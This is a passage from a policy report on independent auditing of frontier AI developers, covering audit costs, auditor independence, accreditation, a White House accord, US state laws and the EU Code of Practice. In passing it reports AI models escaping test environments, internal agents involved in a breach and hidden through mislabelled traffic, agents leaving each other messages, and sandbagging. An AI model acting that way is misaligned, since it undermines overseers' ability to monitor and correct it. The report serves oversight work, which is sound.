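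Government institutes don't depend on developers for money and can use classified information, but they aren't necessarily independent of politicians, and their resources vary. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the government could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money.

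No single candidate could check the whole claim about monitoring. Miles Brundage told Kahn that he wants "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a security-testing firm, a safety non-profit and perhaps a university. A lead auditor would coordinate them and take responsibility for the scope and the conclusions.

Mistakes are most likely where one member's work ends and another's begins. The accountants and the evaluators might each assume that the other has confirmed that every agent appears in the logs, and both could then miss mislabelled traffic of the kind METR found at Anthropic. The lead auditor has to assign somebody to check this, and also needs to see the results of any security tests that the developer has bought separately.

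### What the work costs

Brundage and colleagues gave cost estimates in January 2026 "with very high uncertainty":

| Level | Estimated cost | What this covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | A few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | Around $1 million or more | Several months |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Continuous access and specialised technical checks |

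The estimates for the top two levels are the least reliable, because nobody has done such an audit.

The budget of AVERI, the think tank Brundage founded, gives a rough idea of how much work these sums buy. Kahn reports that AVERI wants $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, $1 million pays for just over two people for a year. METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about 28 person-weeks, which would cost around $250,000 at the same rate. But it dealt with only one question, and METR did not pay to use the models.

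Paying for model access could greatly increase the total cost of an audit. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access when they examined the Hugging Face breach. Paying that much would more than double the price of the cheapest AAL-1 audit. Automation may reduce costs over time, but Brundage and colleagues expect auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

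One AAL-2 audit a year for each of the accord's six signatories would cost about $6 million at the lower estimate, which these companies can easily afford. A start-up might not be able to afford an audit, and might decide not to launch a product. Desai wants the requirements to match the risks so that smaller developers can take part.

### Why the auditor's fee matters

If the developer pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, calls for the simplest safeguard, a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result. An auditor paid this way still has some reason to please the developer, because it will want next year's contract.

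Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. According to Brundage and colleagues, Andersen had to audit work it had helped design, and its internal incentives rewarded staff for pleasing clients. A later American law, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, restricted the mixing of auditing and consulting, but auditors still depended on their clients. Brundage and colleagues see the same dependence at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

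In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a possible threat to its independence. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay below those thresholds. If six developers each paid an auditor $1 million a year and it had no other income, each would provide 16.7% of its fees. The auditor would need about $670,000 a year of other work to bring each share down to 15%, and $4 million to bring it down to 10%. If two of the six paid twice as much as the others, those two would provide 25% each.

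Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor could also work for other kinds of AI companies, but consulting work may create the same conflict of interest that Andersen had.

A large accounting firm would pass the test easily, whether or not it was independent. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, far less than 10% of the annual income of Andersen, which was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. But the partners who worked on Enron's account had much more to lose than the firm as a whole, so an overseer should also ask how a firm pays and promotes the people on each audit.

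Evaluators can lack full independence even when developers don't pay them. METR takes no payment from developers but needs their permission to see anything confidential. An evaluator funded by donations may also have donors with an interest in the result. AVERI, which does not audit companies itself, has accepted money from an AI insurer and from current and former employees of frontier developers. The employees may want more accountability, as Brundage told Kahn, but many people at these companies own shares in them.

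Fear can influence auditors in the same way as money. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Outside auditors are less exposed to this pressure than employees, but those who hope to work for the developer later could still feel some of it.

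### Other ways to pay and choose

Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the audited company pay for an AAL-3 audit. An auditor hired and paid by a developer under the accord therefore can't reach AAL-3, however much access the developer provides. They wanted to see progress on other payment models by the end of 2026, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

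| Who pays or chooses | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fund | Developers pay into a fund and a regulator hires the auditors | The regulator may lack expertise or give in to political pressure |
| Industry levy | Every developer pays a small share of its revenue | If the industry runs the scheme, it can keep the budget small |
| Insurers | An insurer requires and pays for an audit before it covers a developer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to pay for |
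| Business customers | Large buyers share the cost of an audit | Each buyer can wait for the others to pay, and none may ask about internal use |
| Assignment by a third party | An independent body picks the auditor and sets the fee | There may be too few suitable auditors to choose from |

A levy could be as low as 0.01% of revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that would raise $1 million, about the lower estimate for the price of one AAL-2 audit.

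Brundage and colleagues regard insurers as natural employers of auditors because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But the policy limit caps that loss. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $200 million of damage or $20 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that could distinguish these two risks. Some insurers are also trying to exclude AI harm from their policies altogether. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance fits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

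Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If developers paid into a common fund but each picked its own auditor, the auditors would still compete to please them. It would matter much less that the developer paid if an independent body assigned the auditor for three years, set the fee and alone could end the contract.

An independent body can only assign auditors effectively if it has enough to choose from. Suppose it has five on its list. One has sold consulting to the developer, another lacks the biologists the audit needs, and a third is busy at a competitor. That leaves two, so the developer can easily guess which one it will get. The body would also need the power to make the developer cooperate, because a company has more reason to obstruct an auditor it didn't choose.

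The supply of auditors may grow once demand is steady, as it did in product safety, where large testing organisations and specialised start-ups now check products from toys to electronics. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

### Rules for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. People could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or cybersecurity, and organisations could be accredited too. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit. An accredited auditor has the right knowledge but may still be unwilling to stand up to a client. Buyers also have to ask what an accreditation covers, because a firm accredited to check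 company procedures may know little about testing models for deception.

Cooling-off periods keep people from auditing a company soon after working there, or from taking a job there soon after auditing it. In such a small field, a long period could exclude many of the best people. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee work on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. For example, if a developer's former engineer is the only person available who understands its training code, they could explain the code while somebody else judges whether it is safe.

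Brundage and colleagues apply a similar rule to shares. A lead auditor shouldn't directly own shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Selling shares can be hard, because many frontier developers aren't publicly traded. An auditor may also own shares indirectly through an index fund, and Brundage and colleagues think the field still needs more detailed rules for such cases.

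Disclosure lets readers judge conflicts of interest that the rules don't forbid. A public register could list who paid for each audit, what other work the auditor has done for the company, and which of its staff used to work there. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to choose the auditor who asks for the least access. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. In AI audits, it would also discourage a lead auditor who appears independent from putting their name to the work of a subcontractor with a conflict of interest.

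Someone has to enforce these rules. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for financial auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but its standards would need government approval. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. That would offer some protection against pressure from a single government, which critics of the American testing centre fear.

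The overseer could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. The developer would have to keep the model version that the first auditor examined, along with its tools and logs. For example, a second team could not have tested the research model from the Hugging Face breach unless OpenAI had restored it.

The PCAOB's record suggests that an overseer would help without solving the problem. Its inspections have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking. A new body would also take time to set up because it would need a law. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, published at least quarterly. These reports could embarrass a bad auditor but couldn't stop it from auditing.

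Even a careful auditor can examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk and the harms that affect people most. Auditors working under the accord might, for example, examine bioweapons and cyberattacks thoroughly but never check whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves. If the developer and its auditor settle the scope between themselves, nobody represents those teenagers. An overseer could set a minimum scope and consult the public about it.

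The Center also worries that such a system might do more to protect AI companies than people, if a company could use a favourable audit to avoid responsibility when its model causes harm. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support auditing, agree that a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

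## What laws and public pledges require

A developer that agrees on the scope of an audit with its auditor must still follow the law and keep its public pledges. As of December 2026, the leading American developers have made promises to the White House and face new laws in several states. If they sell in Europe, they must also comply with the EU's AI Act. These laws and pledges differ a lot in when outsiders are brought in, what they may see, and who reads the results.

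### The White House accord

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
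2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The auditor therefore examines the company's controls and doesn't necessarily test a model. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the standard the auditor is supposed to apply, which is whether the controls are "operating as intended". But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it wants its monitoring to cover only half of its internal agents, and the monitoring does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls are operating as intended.

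The accord's wording lets the auditor start during training, because the controls have to work then as well as in deployment. The accord doesn't explicitly mention internal use. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause about hacking with incidents in which models from three of the signatories escaped their test environments, so an auditor would have good grounds to examine internal testing too. However, the accord doesn't guarantee the auditor any particular access, and only the board committee is guaranteed to see the findings.

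The deadlines were set later, at the meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an external auditor, an internal safety team and a public roadmap for its technical controls. An auditor hired on that day could examine existing controls but would have to wait for the new ones. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same date to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

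Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, though there could be indirect consequences. For example, public shareholders of Meta or Nvidia might sue under securities law if the company falsely told investors that it had an independent audit.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. The government's task force seems to want more than the accord asks for. In October, it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force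 starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### Promises made in Seoul and Paris

Before the accord, AI companies made a similar promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) says they should also consider results from independent evaluators, as appropriate. These commitments cover the period before training, which the accord doesn't, but a company can keep them without an outside evaluation if it decides one isn't appropriate.

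Nine governments and nine companies signed a similar declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both this and the accord. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, so they could probably keep this promise without changing anything.

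Elsewhere the declaration is more specific. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. An auditor could test this fairly easily by asking staff to stop a group of internal agents and timing how long it takes. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. But nobody has to check that they do, and the declaration sets no date for any of these commitments.

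### The government's review before release

Under the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the outside evaluators are government officials, and a developer may give them a model up to 30 days before release. A draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, long enough for work like METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which took 78 days. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests and perhaps follow up one or two surprising results.

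The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. The order left the details to a framework, which the White House discussed with the leading companies in early August but has not published. The public knows about the framework through journalists' reports, including *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). According to these reports, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework doesn't clearly define either term.

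Officials reportedly considered earlier checkpoints in July but then asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves the developer little time to fix anything. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which is odd from a safety point of view because a developer can't withdraw them after release.

Another reported rule would limit how the developer's own employees use the model during the review. If the report is accurate, this would be unusual among the current rules, though staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. The rule would also discourage volunteering. A developer whose researchers depend on the new model would lose up to a month of work with it, which is a good reason to submit the model late or not at all.

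A coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the policy non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they argue that the review process has to be public and that the government should develop it openly. There is a decent argument for keeping the test questions secret, but it is much harder to justify keeping the definition of a covered model secret, because a small developer can't volunteer for a review if it doesn't know whether its model qualifies.

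Critics also disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that it amounts to a "de facto licensing regime" and could be more burdensome than the previous administration's approach. ARI worries that companies can ignore it. The order gives the government no power to block a launch, so ARI's complaint fits the text better. Thierer could still be right in practice if large customers insist on models that the government has reviewed.

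### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model they release above the computing threshold, but not on models trained with less computing power, however capable those are.

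California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A large developer has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators took part. It could comply by stating that none did. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. Ziosi and colleagues think this will help lawmakers decide what to require later, when more is known. They also say that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach illustrates the need for better incident reporting, because SB 53 didn't require it to be reported.

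SB 53 is rare in covering developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. However, developers write the summaries themselves, and the public can't read them. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is about the lower estimate for the cost of one AAL-2 audit.

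New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the approach of California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor.

Illinois went further in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the results. Developers must have a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance, so an auditor would have written promises to compare with the company's practice.

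*AI Audits*, a memo that compares European and American rules, argues that transparency alone isn't enough and that recurring audits give regulators, insurers and customers something they can verify before harm occurs. That seems right to me, but an audit requirement's value depends on the methods auditors use. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. An annual audit could confirm that a company ran its tests on time without showing that the tests were valid.

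The other two states on the Transparency Coalition's list are preparing to regulate auditors but don't yet require audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and the coalition expects a bill in early 2027. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

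The ban could keep unqualified firms out of the market, but it could also cause problems for specialists. METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in California, and whether METR's reviews would count as audits depends on how the state defines the word. If the definition is broad and registration is slow, the law could delay the outside work its supporters want more of. A developer that hires an auditor under the accord this month should at least check whether the auditor will later have to register.

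### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act itself doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluating. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's Safety and Security Chapter sets out one way of complying, for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

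Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release. The evaluators should get adequate time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. They should also get adequate access, which can include the model's internals and versions with the fewest safeguards.

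There are two exceptions. The first applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer decides this separately for each risk and has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, that it creates no new ways for the harm to happen, and that nothing else about it is likely to raise the risk. A model might therefore need outside testing for cyberattack risks but not for biological weapons risks.

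This exception saves a lot of repeated work when a developer releases a slightly cheaper version of an old model. But like Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with its earlier models, it relies on benchmarks, which reveal little about how a model tends to behave, and on the developer to make the comparison.

The second exception applies when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The Code gives a public call that stays open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then account for the missing outside assurance when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few specialists are available, I expect this exception to apply fairly often. A developer that searches for 20 business days and then gives the evaluators another 20 needs about eight weeks, roughly the average gap between a leading developer's releases.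 If it starts searching only when a release candidate is ready, it will be tempted to hope that nobody applies, because an evaluation would delay the release further.

The Code also says signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the reasoning text and versions with few safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories also promise not to sue evaluators who follow the rules. Few other rules specify what outsiders should get in this much detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, includes independent external assessors in its section on monitoring after release.

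The results go to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model, together with any reports from the outside evaluators. The public may get a summary, but only where one is necessary for dealing with systemic risks. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts and demand access to a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

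Internal use is again the weak point. The Code calls for developers to consider risks throughout a model's life and to run lighter tests at set points in development, but it doesn't require outsiders to be involved at those points. The Act's duties generally apply only to models that a company puts on the European market, so a research model that a developer keeps only for its own work would probably not be covered.

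### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government a much stronger role, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still need the annual audit that Illinois requires.

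The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and in that respect it is the mildest of the three. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her argument is mainly against the NSA's role under the June order. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like any veto over release, this would shift the burden of proof to the developer but wouldn't cover internal use before release.

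The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike the embedded evaluators at OpenAI, they would not need the company's invitation. They could be present before a training run starts or when staff first use a new model. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended behavior harms other people, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

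The government would need staff to do this. At the rate AVERI budgets for its staff, the American testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 21 people. That is three or four for each of the accord's six signatories, with nobody left for the centre's existing work. Evaluators who depend on a government for their jobs might also come under political pressure, which critics already fear at the testing centre. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so a developer that releases a model every two months would release nine before the evaluators arrived.

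### What the rules leave out

The table summarises the position in early December 2026. "Outsider" includes government evaluators.

| Instrument | Who is covered | When the outsider enters | Guaranteed access | Who sees the result | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Six signatories | No set time; auditor hired by 31 December | None | Board committee | No |
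| Paris Declaration | Nine companies | Where appropriate | None | Public, for findings that aren't sensitive | No |
| June order and August framework | Closed models chosen by the NSA director | Up to 30 days before release | Reportedly a nearly final model | Government officials | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, mostly with over $500 million in revenue | No requirement | None | Public learns whether outsiders took part | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
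| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No requirement | None | No audit result to see | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Every year | Unclear | The law has rules on publication | Yes; date of first audit unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Before release, with two exceptions, and after it | Adequate access, including versions with few safeguards | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The Act binds; signing the Code is voluntary |
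| Three federal proposals | Developers of advanced models | Before release (MONITOR); inside the company (SAFE AI) | Unclear | New regulator | No, none is law |

These laws and pledges leave gaps in the earlier example of a model that takes 24 weeks from the start of training to release. No rule now in force requires an outsider to review the training plan or the data before week 0. An auditor hired under the accord could examine the company's controls during training and post-training, but the company can schedule the audit for another time. Staff start using the model in week 16, and no rule requires them to wait for an outsider's opinion. The American government's review could begin around week 20. The European evaluators have to finish by week 24, so with 20 business days they could also start in week 20.

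An annual audit doesn't reliably fill these gaps. If the Illinois auditor visited on one random day a year, the visit would have about a 46% chance of falling within the 24 weeks. The auditor could read the records later and find out what went wrong, but by then customers might already be using the model, or the firm might have built its successor.

Outsiders are even less likely to examine a model that its developer never releases. The government's review would not have covered the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, and the European rules probably would not have either. California would have received the developer's own summary of the risks from internal use. An auditor under the accord or the Illinois law might have examined the controls around the model if the audit's scope had included them.

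## Which parts of an audit firms could standardise together

Laws and pledges leave most details of an audit to the developer and its auditor, so two developers can pass audits that have little in common. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that results are hard to compare because developers view risks differently and nobody has standardised the measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections.

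Developers could settle some of these details together. In its report of 4 August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum describes its members' current practices and says that prescribed standards don't yet exist. It wants more work on identifying qualified assessors, standardising how assessments are conducted and reported, setting rules for access and secure testing, and arranging how to fund assessments and share findings. The list doesn't cover when an audit must take place or whether a developer may block the report, although rules on these would constrain the Forum's members most.

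### What a common rule can gain and lose

A common rule is useful if it saves repeated work, makes results comparable, or stops developers from choosing the auditor with the easiest terms. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, an early proposal for joint testing, warned of "races to the bottom".

Shared rules can also expose secrets or make every audit fail in the same way. Suppose three auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a particular fault. The chance that all three miss it is 2.7% (0.3^3) if their tests are independent, but 30% if they all run the same test.

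| Part of the audit | Saves work | Makes results comparable | Stops firms choosing easy terms | Could expose secrets | Could make audits fail alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum access and test time | A little | Yes | Yes | A little | No |
| Audit triggers | A little | A little | Yes | No | A little |
| Secure facilities and software | Yes | A little | No | Yes | Yes |
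| Test methods | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Report format | Yes | Yes | A little | A little | No |
| Severity ratings | No | Yes | Yes | No | A little |
| Incident alerts | Yes | No | A little | Yes | No |
| Auditor qualifications | Yes | A little | Yes | No | Yes |

### Contract terms

Suppose six developers each want to work with the same eight auditors. If every pair negotiates its own contract, they need 6 × 8 = 48 agreements. If they all accept one template, each of the 6 + 8 = 14 firms only has to adopt it once. A ninth auditor could then adopt the template instead of negotiating six more contracts.

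The saving would be smaller in practice, because each pair still has to agree on scope, dates and price. Suppose a full contract takes 60 hours of lawyers' time to negotiate. With a template, each firm spends 60 hours deciding whether to adopt it, and each pair spends 10 hours agreeing on the remaining details. The 48 separate contracts would take 2,880 hours, and the template would take 14 × 60 + 48 × 10 = 1,320. But if each developer works with only three auditors, there are 18 pairs, and the totals are 1,080 and 1,020 hours. Time saved is therefore a weak argument for a template while developers use only a few auditors. A stronger argument is that a template would stop a developer from shopping around for an auditor that accepts worse terms.

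Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts cover access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. The developer would promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and the contract would preserve evaluators' right to blow the whistle. It would also specify what happens if a court demands the evaluator's documents. Developers worry about this because sharing board minutes or incident reports with an outsider can make it easier for opponents in a lawsuit to get them. Under a standard procedure, the evaluator would tell the developer about the demand where the law allows, and could ask the court to keep the material confidential.

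The main danger is that developers write the template alone. OpenAI's agreements have required testers to get its written approval before publishing confidential findings. If all six developers adopted that clause, an auditor could no longer get better terms elsewhere. Auditors therefore need an equal say in the template, which should set minimum terms that any developer and auditor can agree to improve.

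### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have already written a minimum standard for themselves, called AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released it when the network launched in San Diego in 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from organisations including METR, SecureBio, RAND, AVERI and Transluce itself, as well as Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the American government's testing centre.

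AEF-1 deals with the conditions under which evaluators work and leaves the choice of tests to them. Its conditions fall under three headings:

- **Access** concerns whether evaluators get enough information and time to support their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues cite Stosz and co-authors on developers that withhold information or demand results very quickly, and on the need to inspect a system's intermediate states as well as its final answers.
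- **Independence** concerns the developer's influence over the evaluator. The fixed fee belongs here.
- **Transparency** concerns what readers learn about the evaluation and its limits. METR met this condition when it told readers that OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

AEF-1's known supporters are mostly evaluators, and no developer appears to have publicly adopted it for all its outside testing. This limits its effect, because an evaluator that insists on AEF-1's conditions can lose work to one that doesn't. If the six signatories of the White House accord all promised to hire only auditors working under AEF-1, evaluators could insist on the conditions without losing those firms' work to less strict competitors.

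In 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum followed AEF-1 with its minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues say that, besides keeping editorial control and avoiding other significant business with the developer, evaluators should disclose and manage conflicts of interest and refuse any payment or reward that depends on the outcome. Developers are most likely to object to editorial control, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly want a large say in what evaluators publish.

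### Minimum access and test time

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and model weights protected. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as the developer's staff who do similar work, and would make the developer give a reason for refusing any request. Draft European rules on the Commission's evaluations similarly mention all the levels of access that a provider's own employees have, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed. The Institute cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging" and based on limited information about the model.

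Giving auditors the same access as the developer's own safety team is easier to standardise than a list of files, because the rule still applies when the developer's tools change. But auditors would see very little at a company whose safety team sees very little, so the standard also needs a fixed minimum level of access.

The minimum access that a joint standard guarantees should depend on what the auditor is trying to find out. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, access to one hidden layer made artificial auditors much better at detecting lies but hardly helped them measure fairness. A standard could therefore guarantee many queries for a fairness audit, some access to internals for a deception audit, and logs for an audit of monitoring.

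The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for an audit, but how much an auditor can do also depends on the token budget. OpenAI cites hacking tests by AISI in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor with ten days and a large token budget might find an ability that another would miss in 20 days with a small one, so the minimum should cover both days and tokens.

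A minimum can easily become the most that any developer offers, so the standard should let auditors ask for more time to settle open questions. METR's investigators at OpenAI got two extra visits for this purpose.

### Audit triggers

A standard for triggers would list the events that a developer must report to its auditor and set a deadline for reporting them. Charnock and colleagues suggest large gains in capability, new tools or more computing power for a model in use, changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions, serious incidents, and signs that a safeguard has failed. The developer and auditor would then decide whether to start a new review. The EU's Code already calls for lighter tests at set points in development, but it does not require outsiders to take part.

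With a common list, a developer couldn't decide after an awkward event that it didn't count. The notices would go only to the auditor, so competitors would learn nothing about the developer's plans.

Charnock and colleagues object that triggers are hard to define precisely and that many of the triggering events are visible only inside the company. They would prefer evaluators to be at the company continuously, with triggers prompting closer investigations. Until that is possible, the auditor could pick 20 changes at random from the company's records and check whether the company reported the ones it should have.

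A shared list of reasons to start a review could also leave every firm with the same gap. Before 2026, few people would have listed "agents discover that they can leave each other messages in a package store". Auditors should therefore also be able to start a review for reasons that aren't on the list.

### Secure facilities and software

Without a joint standard, six developers might each vet the same auditor. They could instead agree to accept one background check and one set of security rules, covering company-managed devices, two-factor logins, records of activity, and what happens to an auditor's notes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that approves auditors, or a trusted contractor, carry out the security checks.

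Some shared software already exists. AISI developed Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests, and METR moved its tests there from an older system called Vivaria. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* describes Hawk, a METR platform that runs Inspect tasks on Amazon's cloud and manages isolation, passwords, logs and results. If all six developers supported one interface, an auditor could write a test once and run it at each of them.

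The more software auditors share, the more damage one bug can do. A scoring error could distort results at all six companies, and a security hole in a shared sandbox could let agents escape at all six. The developers could limit this risk by standardising only the formats for tests, logs and results, and letting auditors choose the software that runs the tests. Auditors could also repeat a small sample of tests on different software.

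The Frontier Model Forum warns that some tests depend on technical infrastructure that developers can't share securely. Even with a common interface, those tests would still need on-site work or an enclave.

### Test methods

Whether auditors should use the same methods depends on why they are testing. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes:

| Purpose | What the outsider does | Should the method be common? |
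| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation | Reruns the developer's tests, reviews their design, or checks the reasoning from results to conclusion | Yes, the outsider needs the same prompts and scoring |
| Robustness | Applies different methods or attacks the safeguards | No, the aim is to find what the developer's methods miss |
| Supplementation | Designs tests in a field where the developer lacks expertise | Rarely, because the work is made to measure |

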